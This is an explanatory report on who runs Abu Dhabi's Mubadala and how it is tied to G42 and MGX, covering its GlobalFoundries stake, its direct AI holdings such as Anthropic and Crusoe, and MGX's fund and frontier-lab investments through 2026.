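# Mubadala's leadership and its stakes in AI compute, MGX and G42

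## Who runs Mubadala, and how is it tied to G42 and MGX?

Mubadala Investment Company is a sovereign investor. It is wholly owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and invests on that government's behalf. It managed $385 billion at the end of 2025. Mubadala is the majority shareholder of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and holds a minority stake in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. Mubadala and G42 were founding partners of MGX, an investment firm that invests in AI companies and data centres. Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, also sits on the boards of G42 and MGX.

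Who owns each of these companies and who makes its decisions are separate questions, and the answers differ from one company to the next. News reports often treat the companies as a single pool of Abu Dhabi money, and Mubadala's own publicity encourages this. Its release on its 2025 results, carried by Zawya, listed among the year's highlights a patient-records programme at M42, a health company Mubadala launched with G42, and the purchase of a data-centre operator by a partnership that MGX had set up with the American asset manager BlackRock. Mubadala did neither in its own name.

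Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, together with the chips, data centres and electricity behind it. A foundry is a company, such as GlobalFoundries, that manufactures chips designed by other firms. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that develops the most capable AI models.

### Origins, board and size

Mubadala grew out of two older state companies. Abu Dhabi created the International Petroleum Investment Company (IPIC) in 1984 to build on its oil wealth, and Mubadala Development Company in 2002 to give the emirate income from sources other than oil. In January 2017 it placed both under a new parent, Mubadala Investment Company. Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, the ruler at the time, appointed the first board by decree. *President names Mubadala Investment Company's board members*, published by Emirates 24/7, lists Crown Prince Mohamed bin Zayed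 as chairman, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed as vice-chairman and Al Mubarak as managing director.

Sheikh Mohamed has since become ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE, and his brother Sheikh Mansour, the country's vice-president and a deputy prime minister, now chairs Mubadala. Zawya's *Mubadala board reconstituted with Mansour bin Zayed as chairman* reported that the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, an Abu Dhabi government body, appointed him when it reconstituted the whole board by resolution. Most of the board's seven members hold government posts, and Aletihad reported that the same seven attended the meeting that approved the 2025 accounts. Besides Mansour and Al Mubarak, they are Sheikh Theyab bin Mohamed, a son of the president; Sultan Al Jaber, the industry minister; Suhail Al Mazrouei, the energy minister; Saif Ghobash, secretary-general of the Abu Dhabi Executive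 Council; and Abdulhamid Saeed.

The portfolio grew by 17% in 2025. Mubadala invested AED 143 billion (about $39 billion) during the year, a fifth more than in 2024, and received AED 138 billion in proceeds, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala records growth in assets proceeds and deployments in 2025*. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala soars after dealmaking spree* (2026) described that pace of investment as the highest in at least eight years. Outside fund managers chose some of the investments, because a subsidiary, the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, placed $19 billion with them in 2025. The larger figure of $430 billion that also circulates is for another subsidiary, Mubadala Capital, which manages money for clients, and it does not measure what the Abu Dhabi government owns.

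Mubadala's internal rate of return was 10.7% a year over five years and 10.3% over ten. This is the steady yearly growth rate that would account for all the money paid in and taken out. Mubadala has not published annual revenue or net income since 2021, and its headline results don't show what its AI investments earned last year.

The United States is Mubadala's largest market. In August 2026 Ahmed Saeed Al Calily, Mubadala's chief strategy and risk officer, put the American share at about 44% of the portfolio, or some $170 billion (Al Bayan, *مبادلة تستثمر 170 مليار دولار في الولايات المتحدة*, 2026). He said the sectors included AI infrastructure, semiconductors, health care, energy and advanced manufacturing. The American holdings include more than 80 direct investments (Fitzgerald, *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests*, 2026). Nearly a quarter of the portfolio is in the UAE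 (Khaleej Times, *Mubadala assets hit $385b as UAE sovereign funds boost global clout*). Mubadala therefore has nearly twice as much money in America as in its own country, which partly explains why its executives care so much about Washington.

### Khaldoon Al Mubarak and the people under him

Al Mubarak, born in Abu Dhabi in 1976, has a degree in economics and finance from Tufts University. He then worked for the state oil company ADNOC, the UAE Offsets Group and the gas company Dolphin Energy. He has led Mubadala since 2002, according to the Milken Institute's *Khaldoon Al Mubarak*, counting from the founding of the older Mubadala Development Company. He was in charge when Mubadala created GlobalFoundries in 2009, long before most investors thought of chips as an AI asset.

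He is a government official as well as an investor. He has belonged to the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, since 2006, and is the founding chairman of the Executive Affairs Authority, which gives Sheikh Mohamed strategic policy advice. Since 2018 he has also been the president's special envoy to China. American officials have worried for years that technology sold to the UAE could end up in China. When Mubadala agreed in 2023 to buy a majority of the New York investment firm Fortress, the US committee that screens foreign takeovers examined the UAE's Chinese ties for months before approving the deal in May 2024. The envoy post does not show that Al Mubarak favours China, but it means he handles a relationship Washington distrusts while overseeing $170 billion of American assets that depend on Washington's goodwill.

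The World Economic Forum's *Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak* also lists him as a member of the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which reconstituted Mubadala's board. Al Mubarak therefore belongs to the body that chose the directors who supervise him, and he is one of those directors. Shareholders in a listed Western company would object to this arrangement, but Mubadala's only shareholder is the Abu Dhabi government, of which he is a part.

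Mubadala's formal division of labour is fairly conventional. The board reviews and approves strategy and business plans each year and delegates parts of the executive management to the chief executive and an Investment Committee, according to Universal Asset Owners' *Mubadala Investment Company*. A smaller executive committee of the board shares the oversight, according to Mubadala's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*, published by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF). The principles are a voluntary code of conduct for sovereign funds.

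Below Al Mubarak, Waleed Al Muhairi, the deputy group chief executive, probably has the most say over individual deals. He oversees the whole portfolio and sits on the Investment Committee, which writes the investment guidelines and reviews proposed investments. He also chairs the Investment and Business Planning Committee, which approves transactions up to a certain value and draws up the annual and multi-year plans, according to the Milken Institute's *Waleed Al Mokarrab Al Muhairi*. The committee he chairs could presumably approve a modest AI investment on its own, but not a multi-billion-dollar one.

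Al Calily is responsible for strategy and risk, which in practice includes explaining Mubadala's US portfolio to American audiences. Carlos Obeid, the chief financial officer, is responsible for the money available to invest, and group finance supplies performance reports to the board's executive committee. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, who was very important to Mubadala's AI work, ran the Direct Investments platform, which buys stakes in companies directly, until he left in 2024 to become chief executive of MGX.

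### G42 and the companies it built with Mubadala

G42 is a holding company for AI and cloud businesses, founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018. Its subsidiaries run data centres, rent out cloud computing, analyse data for governments and develop language models, including the Arabic-English model Jais. The group had about 25,000 employees in 2024. Peng Xiao is its chief executive, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, another brother of the president, is its chairman and controlling shareholder. Sheikh Tahnoon is also the UAE's national security adviser and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. Since 2023 he has chaired the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign fund larger than Mubadala.

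In November 2020, Mubadala transferred Khazna, a data-centre operator, and Injazat, an information-technology firm, to G42 in exchange for a minority stake in G42. Injazat later became part of Core42, G42's cloud business. Mubadala did not state the percentage it holds in G42 in its 2025 results release, so outsiders can safely say little more than that it is a minority shareholder.

Two American investors later put money into G42. Silver Lake, a private equity firm, paid $800 million for a minority stake in April 2021. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. By then G42 had promised to cut its ties to Chinese suppliers.

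The companies Mubadala and G42 have in common are the clearest sign of how closely they work. TRENDS MENA's *Abu Dhabi launches technology investment company MGX* reported that the announcement of MGX's launch in March 2024 credited the two with building Khazna, M42 and Space42 together. The arrangements between them differ considerably across these companies.

Khazna, a data centre company, matters most for compute. When G42 acquired it, it had three data centres with a combined capacity of 40 megawatts, measured by the electrical power their computers can draw. In 2021 G42 and the telecoms group e&, formerly Etisalat, agreed to merge their data centres into Khazna. G42 took 60% of the enlarged company and e& took 40%, and the plan was for 12 facilities with a capacity of 300 megawatts. In February 2025 e& announced that it would sell its 40% to G42, Silver Lake and MGX. On those terms G42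 is the majority owner, and MGX and Silver Lake hold minority stakes. Mubadala has not owned Khazna directly for several years and now has only an indirect interest, through its shares in G42 and its part in MGX.

M42 began as more of a merger of equals, combining G42's health business with Mubadala Health. The two announced the deal in October 2022 and launched M42 the following April. M42 runs hospitals, clinics and laboratories, with more than 20,000 staff and over 480 clinics in 26 countries, and it uses AI and genetic data in treating patients. Mubadala's interest shows in M42's leadership pages, which include *Waleed Al Mokarrab Al Muhairi*, a profile of Mubadala's deputy chief executive. M42 matters to AI as a user of the technology and a holder of medical data, but it has little to do with who controls chips.

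Space42, which came last, combines Bayanat, G42's mapping and geospatial firm, with Yahsat, a satellite operator from Mubadala's portfolio. The merger took effect in October 2024, about seven months after the MGX announcement had listed it as an achievement. Space42 trades on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, sells satellite communications and applies AI to satellite images.

### Who sits where

The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, a government body chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, announced MGX with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Tahnoon also became chairman of MGX, and Al Mubarak became vice-chairman. The New York lawyer Martin Edelman, a longtime adviser to the ruling family, was not on the first list of directors but had joined by the second board meeting, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX second board meeting*. The line-up has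 been stable since, and the same six people met in February 2026, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026). In October Tahnoon chaired another meeting, which Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi, Peng Xiao and Edelman attended, and Al Idrissi was still managing director and chief executive, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026).

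| Person | Mubadala | G42 | MGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | No board seat | Chairman and controlling shareholder | Chairman |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Managing director and group chief executive | Director | Vice-chairman |
| Peng Xiao | No board seat | Group chief executive and director | Director |
| Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi | Former head of Direct Investments | No board seat | Managing director and chief executive |
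| Jassem Al Zaabi | No board seat | Director | Director |
| Martin Edelman | No board seat | Director | Director |

Al Mubarak is the only person with a seat on the boards of Mubadala, MGX and G42, but his titles suggest that he runs only Mubadala. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42. Al Mubarak is second to him at MGX and an ordinary director at G42, where he represents a minority shareholder.

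Five of MGX's six directors also sit on G42's board, while only Al Mubarak also sits on Mubadala's. The only G42 directors not on MGX's board are Smith of Microsoft and Egon Durban of Silver Lake, the two who represent American investors. Judging by its board, MGX looks much more like a sister company of G42 than a subsidiary of Mubadala, even though Mubadala supplied its chief executive and committed more capital to it in 2025.

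These board seats may reveal less about influence than they seem to. Al Zaabi chairs Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance, so he may well represent the emirate's treasury more than G42. Al Idrissi worked under Al Mubarak before he worked under Tahnoon. The published accounts of MGX's meetings come from state media and government offices and list attendees and topics but no votes, so outsiders can't tell whether Al Mubarak has ever opposed an investment there, or what happened if he did. A serious dispute between Mubadala and MGX would probably never reach a vote. The president, Sheikh Mohamed, would most likely settle it, since one of his brothers chairs Mubadala, another chairs MGX, and Al Mubarak's own agency advises the president.

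## What AI chips, data centres and companies does Mubadala own directly?

GlobalFoundries is by far the largest AI-related holding that Mubadala has in its own name. Mubadala holds nearly three-quarters of the shares and can choose most of the board, so Khaldoon Al Mubarak doesn't have to share authority there with Sheikh Tahnoon, as he does at MGX and G42. At the price buyers paid in May 2026, the stake was worth about $34 billion, or roughly 9% of everything Mubadala managed at the end of 2025. Mubadala has also invested far smaller amounts of its own money in Anthropic, the data-centre builder Crusoe and a few other companies.

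GlobalFoundries makes parts that carry data between the processors that train and run AI models, and from 2028 it expects to make a layer that joins those processors to their memory. It does not make the processors themselves, so the size of the stake is a poor guide to how much AI compute Mubadala owns.

### How Abu Dhabi came to own a chipmaker

The American processor designer AMD struggled to pay for its own factories because each new generation of chips needed a more expensive plant. In March 2009 it moved the factories into a new company, GlobalFoundries. Most of the fresh capital came from the Advanced Technology Investment Company (ATIC), which belonged to the Abu Dhabi government. Mubadala already owned shares in AMD and later absorbed ATIC. AMD gave up its last shares in GlobalFoundries in 2012 but stayed on as a customer.

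Two acquisitions made GlobalFoundries much bigger. Later in 2009 ATIC bought Chartered Semiconductor, a Singapore foundry, for about $1.8 billion and merged it into GlobalFoundries, which until then had depended almost entirely on AMD's orders. Because IBM's chip business was losing money, IBM agreed in 2014 to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it over. The deal closed in 2015 and gave GlobalFoundries plants in New York and Vermont, many patents, and a role making secure chips for the Pentagon.

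In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same space. Only a few companies could still afford to develop new generations, and GlobalFoundries had too few customers to spread the cost over. AMD moved its most advanced chips to the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which makes AMD's AI processors today. GlobalFoundries turned to specialised chips for phones, cars and radio equipment, where a generation several years old is good enough.

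The 2018 decision was probably right, though it looks expensive now that the AI boom has made advanced chips enormously profitable for TSMC. Intel and Samsung had far more money, and both still fell behind TSMC. Because of that decision, Mubadala's majority stake in a large foundry gives it no supply of leading AI processors.

GlobalFoundries listed on Nasdaq in October 2021 at $47 a share. Mubadala kept about 89% of the company.

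### How much of GlobalFoundries Mubadala still owns

Further sales reduced the holding to 450,387,613 shares, or 81.0%, by the end of 2025, according to *Mubadala* (2026), a set of unsigned research notes on GlobalFoundries' annual report. The next largest shareholder, the American fund manager Fidelity, had 10%. Mubadala sold shares three more times in the first half of 2026.

| Date | Shares Mubadala held | Stake | Sales since the previous date |
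|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 450,387,613 | 81.0% | |
| 31 March 2026 | 423,042,773 | 77.05% | 27.3 million shares |
| 27 April 2026 | 421,573,756 | about 76.8% | 1.5 million shares |
| 30 June 2026 | 399,573,756 | 72.82% | 22 million shares |

GlobalFoundries (2026) announced that, in the March transaction, Mubadala would offer 20 million shares to the public and the company would spend about $300 million of its own cash buying more of Mubadala's shares. The public offering was a secondary sale, meaning that Mubadala sold existing shares, so it raised no money for GlobalFoundries. Buyers paid $42 a share, less than investors had paid at the listing more than four years earlier. The buyback reduced the total number of shares, which softened the fall in Mubadala's percentage stake.

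Large shareholders report their holdings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on a form called Schedule 13G. Mubadala's *Schedule 13G* (2026) for 31 March gives the 77.05% figure and discloses the smaller April sale. That sale probably came from an option that let the banks running the March offering buy up to 3 million extra shares.

On 26 May Mubadala launched a block trade, a single large sale to institutional investors. Mubadala's *Schedule 13G* (2026) confirms its remaining holding on 30 June, which was 23,469,017 shares lower than on 31 March. That difference matches the April sale plus exactly 22 million shares, so Mubadala evidently sold nothing else that quarter.

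Accounts of the proceeds from the May sale differ. Cleary Gottlieb's *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares for $1.8 Billion* (2026) has some authority because the law firm represented the seller. EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala capitalizes on US stock rally with USD 1.9 bn GlobalFoundries sale* gave a slightly higher total and reported that Mubadala had marketed the shares at $86.30 to $86.80 each, or about $1.9 billion for 22 million shares. Estimates close to $2 billion seem to use a price of $89.96, which was apparently that day's closing price and not what the buyers paid.

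Mubadala therefore raised about $3 billion in the first half of the year by selling 11% of its GlobalFoundries holding. The shares it sold in March would have fetched twice as much eleven weeks later. After the May sale, Camilla Languille, co-head of Mubadala's private equity business, said Mubadala remained "highly committed" to the company's strategy, EnterpriseAM reported. Its remaining stake supports her claim so far, since an investor planning to exit would probably not have kept almost 400 million shares after the price had doubled.

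Mubadala's percentage stake in GlobalFoundries has fallen since June because the company issued new shares to the US government in September. Mubadala would now own about 71.5% if it has sold no more shares.

### What GlobalFoundries makes for AI

An AI data centre contains thousands of processors that constantly exchange data. Copper wires lose too much of the signal and use too much power over more than a short distance, so operators connect the machines with optical fibre. A transceiver at each end of the fibre turns electrical signals into light and back. GlobalFoundries makes silicon photonics chips, which handle the light in these transceivers, and silicon-germanium chips, which drive the outgoing signal and amplify the incoming one.

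Communications infrastructure and data centres are the fastest-growing part of GlobalFoundries. Johansen (2026), in *GlobalFoundries Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reported that the segment brought in about 17% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $320 million out of $1.9 billion. Its sales were 81% higher than a year before. Cars accounted for about 19% of revenue and phones for just under a third. Hsiao (2026), in *GlobalFoundries revenue rises 13% as data center demand offsets mobile decline*, described the company's revenue base as moving from smartphones to AI networking. That fits the trend, although phones still bring in nearly twice as much as this segment.

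Tim Breen, GlobalFoundries' chief executive, expects about $500 million of silicon photonics revenue in 2026, around 7% of the company's sales at their current pace. He wants annualised photonics revenue to reach $1 billion by the end of 2027, a year earlier than he previously forecast, and plans to roughly triple production capacity during 2027. These are the company's own targets, but some evidence supports them. GlobalFoundries is working with more than 50 photonics customers, including seven of the ten largest transceiver suppliers, and some customers have paid in advance for silicon-germanium capacity.

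In October 2026 GlobalFoundries also agreed to supply TSMC with interposers, thin layers of silicon that sit beneath several chips in one package and connect them. KSL's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC* described the part as a link between AI processors and memory chips. AI processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and placing the two side by side on an interposer shortens the wait. Many leading AI processors use TSMC's version of this packaging, called CoWoS.

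GlobalFoundries' agreement with TSMC is worth $2 billion over five years. Spread evenly, it would add $400 million a year, about 5% of current sales. Volume production should begin in Malta, New York, in the first half of 2028, and TSMC will pay part of the equipment cost, according to Johansen. Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026) reported that GlobalFoundries' shares rose by as much as 7% on the news.

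An interposer is mostly wiring, so it doesn't need the newest manufacturing process, and GlobalFoundries can make one even though it stopped pursuing the newest processes in 2018. GlobalFoundries will be one supplier to TSMC's packaging business. TSMC keeps the harder and more valuable work and decides whose processors get the finished packages, so GlobalFoundries will have no say over who receives AI chips.

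### The US government becomes a shareholder

GlobalFoundries has taken public money from Washington for years, and in 2026 the government began to take shares in the company as well. That year it signed two research deals with the Commerce Department under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. In July it announced a letter of intent for $300 million towards silicon photonics (GlobalFoundries, 2026). In September the department signed a final award of up to $375 million for quantum computing chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries*, 2026).

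That same month GlobalFoundries issued 9.9 million shares to the government. *GlobalFoundries (NASDAQ: GFS) revenue rises 13%* (Rich, 2026) reports that the company booked a $441 million charge for the shares, which turned a profitable third quarter into a $270 million loss. The charge used no cash, but it showed how much value existing shareholders, above all Mubadala, were giving up.

The two research awards most likely carry two separate stakes. The September shares amount to just under 2% of the company, and their timing links them to the quantum award. Breen told Reuters in October that the government's stake would rise from 3% to 7% (Dina, 2026, *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*). The rest of the 3% must come from another agreement, probably the photonics award. Neither Breen nor the department has published a breakdown that would confirm this.

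The further 4% accompanied a plan, which GlobalFoundries announced on 14 October, for Japan to provide up to $21 billion for two new plants at the company's Malta site. The money is part of the $550 billion that Tokyo promised to invest in the United States under a trade deal. Associated Press' *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York* (2026) reported that President Trump said the government would receive shares in GlobalFoundries, as it had in Intel. The share agreement is formally separate from the Japanese funding.

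About $10 billion will go to the first plant, which should open in 2029. The partners will decide on the second before the end of 2028, depending on demand. Each plant would add about 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a year, roughly a third of what GlobalFoundries ships now.

The US government and Japanese interests will jointly own both plants, while GlobalFoundries will supply the technology, run the plants and collect fees for at least 20 years, Dina reported. Breen told investors that GlobalFoundries should earn about as much profit per wafer as it would from a plant it had built itself. Mubadala therefore gets a share of the income without paying for construction, but it will not own any of the buildings or machines. The plants have little to do with AI, since they will make chips for cars, industrial equipment and communications networks. Early customers include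 Apple and the Japanese chipmaker Renesas.

The Japanese money freed some American money for AI-related work. Without increasing the total award, GlobalFoundries and the Commerce Department redirected up to $955 million of an existing CHIPS award to silicon photonics, silicon-germanium and advanced packaging in New York and Vermont. In return, GlobalFoundries promised to raise its own investment at those sites to $5 billion, according to Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment*.

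GlobalFoundries expects to have about 600 million shares from 2027, including some it has yet to issue. If Mubadala sells no more, its 399.6 million shares will make up about two-thirds of the company. Mubadala could sell nearly 100 million shares, over four times the block it sold in May, before losing its majority.

### What the majority lets Mubadala decide

Mubadala's rights come from its votes and from a shareholder agreement signed at the 2021 listing. The agreement ties the number of directors Mubadala may nominate to the size of its stake. Above 50%, it nominates a majority of the board. Between 40% and 50%, it nominates half, and the proportion falls in steps until the agreement lapses below 5%. Only Mubadala can remove the directors it has nominated, and it can remove any of the others with its votes.

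Mubadala can also veto a sale of control of GlobalFoundries, or major changes to the company's constitution or capital structure, as long as it owns at least 30% of the company. It could therefore sell more than half of its remaining shares and still block a takeover.

The research notes list five GlobalFoundries directors as Mubadala's nominees: Carlos Obeid, Mubadala's chief financial officer; Martin Edelman, who sits on the boards of G42 and MGX; Languille; Marc Antaki; and Samer Halawa. Breen and his chief financial officer, Sam Franklin, both worked for Mubadala before they joined GlobalFoundries' management. Al Mubarak is not on the board.

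American security rules limit what Mubadala gains from its ownership. According to Semiconductor Digest, the New York and Vermont plants hold Trusted Foundry accreditation, which lets them make secure chips for the US government. When a company under foreign control does classified work, the Pentagon normally requires an agreement that shields the work from the owner. Such agreements usually put American citizens with security clearances in charge of the classified business and bar the owner's representatives from seeing it.

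Under rules of this kind, Mubadala can take its share of the profit from defence chips but should not see their designs or learn what they are for. It keeps its influence over ordinary commercial matters, such as who runs the company and how fast to expand photonics. The US government's 7% stake won't change the outcome of a shareholder vote. The government's influence over GlobalFoundries comes mostly from its subsidies, defence orders and power to review foreign ownership, all of which it had before it owned any shares.

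### Anthropic, Crusoe and other direct holdings

Mubadala first acquired a stake in Anthropic through the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX had invested about $500 million in the frontier lab before collapsing in November 2022, and the people winding it up had to sell its assets to repay customers. In March 2024 they agreed to sell about two-thirds of the Anthropic shares for $884 million. Court filings show that the largest buyer was a Mubadala subsidiary, ATIC Third International Investment Company, which paid about $500 million at $30 a share.

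This too was a secondary sale, so the money went to FTX's creditors and not to Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that FTX's shares carried no votes, so the purchase gave Mubadala little or no say in how the lab is run. It is unclear whether Mubadala still holds the shares. MGX has invested in Anthropic separately, so a report of "Abu Dhabi's stake" in the lab could mean either investor or both.

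Mubadala has invested in Crusoe, an American company that began by running cryptocurrency mines on waste gas from oil fields and now builds AI data centres, including the campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. Mubadala took part in Crusoe's $600 million fundraising in late 2024. In October 2025 Mubadala Capital, the subsidiary that manages money for clients, and the American firm Valor Equity Partners led another round of about $1.4 billion, which valued Crusoe at more than $10 billion. Some of the money in that round may have belonged to Mubadala Capital's clients, so it would be wrong to count the whole investment as the Abu Dhabi government's. Both investments were for minority stakes, and these don't come with use of Crusoe's computers, which goes to its customers.

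Mubadala also led a funding round of more than $500 million in 2022 for Princeton Digital Group, a Singapore company that operates data centres across Asia.

In September 2026 Mubadala reached an agreement with Together AI, a San Francisco company that rents out compute and helps customers train and run open models, whose weights anyone can download. Such an agreement can cover computing capacity or joint projects without Mubadala buying shares, so Together AI is better described as a partner than as a holding.

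## What is MGX, and what does it own?

MGX invests Abu Dhabi state money and, more recently, money from outside investors. It owns shares in three competing frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. These are minority stakes, and MGX probably owns only 1% or 2% of Anthropic. But it is reportedly the largest shareholder in Aligned, one of the biggest American data centre operators.

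### Who founded MGX and who owns it

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). In January 2024 Sheikh Mohamed created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council to set the emirate's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. The council announced MGX on 11 March, The National (2024) reported.

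The term "founding partner" is too loose to show who owns MGX. Mubadala and G42, the two founding partners, both supplied directors. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Edge Malaysia, that the two would keep their existing portfolios, while MGX would make its own deals with new money from the Abu Dhabi government. Semafor, however, described Mubadala and G42 as MGX's first backers. Both accounts could be true, since the government owns Mubadala and could have sent some of the money through it.

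Neither Mubadala nor G42 appears to have published what percentage of MGX it owns. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of an MGX investment ultimately belongs to Mubadala, and any figure that combines Mubadala's own stakes with its share of MGX's would be a guess.

MGX invests in semiconductors, AI infrastructure (data centres and the networks that connect them), and AI technology and applications, which includes models, software, data, life sciences and robotics. From the start, MGX's backers expected its assets to pass $100 billion within a few years.

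### How MGX invests, and what Fund I is

MGX aims to complete about $10 billion of deals a year. Many are in funding rounds that most investors can't join. Semafor, drawing on a Bloomberg profile, attributed this access to MGX's New York office of venture capital and private equity veterans, other global funds' eagerness to invest alongside it, and its two powerful principals, Sheikh Tahnoon and Khaldoon Al Mubarak. Al Mubarak therefore seems to do more at MGX than attend board meetings, although it isn't clear which deals he helped to win.

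MGX also manages other people's money alongside its own, as a private equity firm does. On 1 July 2026 it announced that it had closed MGX Fund I at $49 billion, above a target of $45 billion, and that the fund had already invested in 14 companies. Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside money on this scale, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

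*Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, notes that the $49 billion consists of commitments. Investors in such a fund usually promise a sum and pay it in stages, when the manager finds something to buy. At $10 billion a year, $49 billion would last about five years.

Fund I holds stakes in OpenAI, SpaceX, Khazna, TikTok, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and the data-centre builder Vantage, among others. MGX invested in Binance in early 2025, more than a year before the fund closed. Either Fund I began investing long before it finished raising money, or it took over stakes that MGX already held. Either way, outside investors now share in some of MGX's best-known holdings, so the Abu Dhabi government does not own all of them outright.

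The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* reports that MGX described the fund's investors only as institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Bloomberg's sources mentioned sovereign funds from the region and pension funds. MGX has not said how much came from Abu Dhabi bodies such as Mubadala, which is the most important thing outsiders don't know about the fund. Fund I is largely a new channel for state money if Abu Dhabi supplied most of the $49 billion, but if outsiders did, MGX directs far more capital than the emirate has put at risk.

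### The "$100 billion of AI capital"

People easily confuse money raised, invested and held, as the half-year results published in September 2026 by Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the emirate's financial centre, show. At the top of the results, ADGM (2026) announced that institutions there had "deployed" $100 billion in AI-focused capital. Further down, it described more than $100 billion in AI investment as "held" by companies in the centre, with MGX as the anchor.

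In *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, Dina (2026) distinguishes the money a fund holds from the money it has deployed. A fund has already spent the money it has deployed, but may not yet have used the money it holds. The value of an investment can also change after purchase. If MGX buys shares for $1 billion and their price doubles, it has invested $1 billion and holds shares worth $2 billion. Money that an investor has signed a commitment to provide but not yet paid counts as raised, although MGX has not invested it or, strictly, received it.

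Dina attributed about half of the $100 billion to MGX because of the $49 billion fund. This guess is reasonable but assumes that ADGM counted the fund's full commitments. Finance Magnates' *ADGM Workforce Grows by Nearly 2,000 in Q2 as Licenses Near 14,000* reported that ADGM did not identify the assets behind its total or explain the calculation. MGX's share could be larger if ADGM included investments outside Fund I, or smaller if it counted only money already spent. The total is best treated as publicity for the financial centre. It is also easily confused with MGX's separate target of $100 billion in assets.

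### OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Isomorphic Labs

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, seven months after MGX launched. It has invested in OpenAI repeatedly since, including in a 2025 round that valued the lab at $300 billion. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, counted MGX's 2026 investment in OpenAI as its fifth follow-on. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) lists the other large funding rounds for AI labs that MGX joined in the first half of 2026.

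| Company | Date of round | Total raised by all investors | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | Participant |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | Participant |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | Co-lead |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | Co-lead |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | Participant |
| Isomorphic Labs | November 2026 | $5 billion | Participant |

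The totals cover entire funding rounds, not just MGX's own spending. The four AI lab rounds of 2026 add up to $237 billion, nearly five times what MGX raised for Fund I.

An investor can co-lead a funding round while supplying a fairly small share of the money. Anthropic named seven leads for its $30 billion round in February, including MGX and the Singaporean sovereign fund GIC. Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had cited people familiar with the talks as saying MGX would provide hundreds of millions of dollars. If that was right, MGX supplied at most about 3% of the total. In Anthropic's May round, which included $15 billion that investors had promised earlier, GIC (2026) listed MGX among the "significant investors" rather than the six co-leads.

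Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave the best clue so far to what MGX owns. MGX bought more shares in the offering, Varghese reported. An MGX spokesperson then told Bloomberg that its whole stake had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. That gain excludes what MGX paid for the shares, so the stake was worth more than that.

At that price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.7 trillion, based on the share count from its filing given in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). MGX owned at least 1.2% of the company. The true figure is higher, though probably not by much, because this estimate leaves out what MGX paid for its shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, each more than ten times the size of MGX's.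 American listing documents have to name only the holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and MGX's stake is almost certainly too small to be listed.

The gain is also too large to have come mainly from the February round. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion then, so even $900 million invested in that round would have gained only about $3 billion by November. Money invested in the May round, at a $965 billion valuation, would have grown less. Most of the $20 billion probably came from shares that MGX bought before February, when Anthropic was much cheaper, unless its February investment was far bigger than Bloomberg's sources expected. These shares are separate from those that Mubadala bought out of the FTX bankruptcy. The profit is unrealised, and Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 the next day, which by the same calculation reduced it by at least $1.7 billion.

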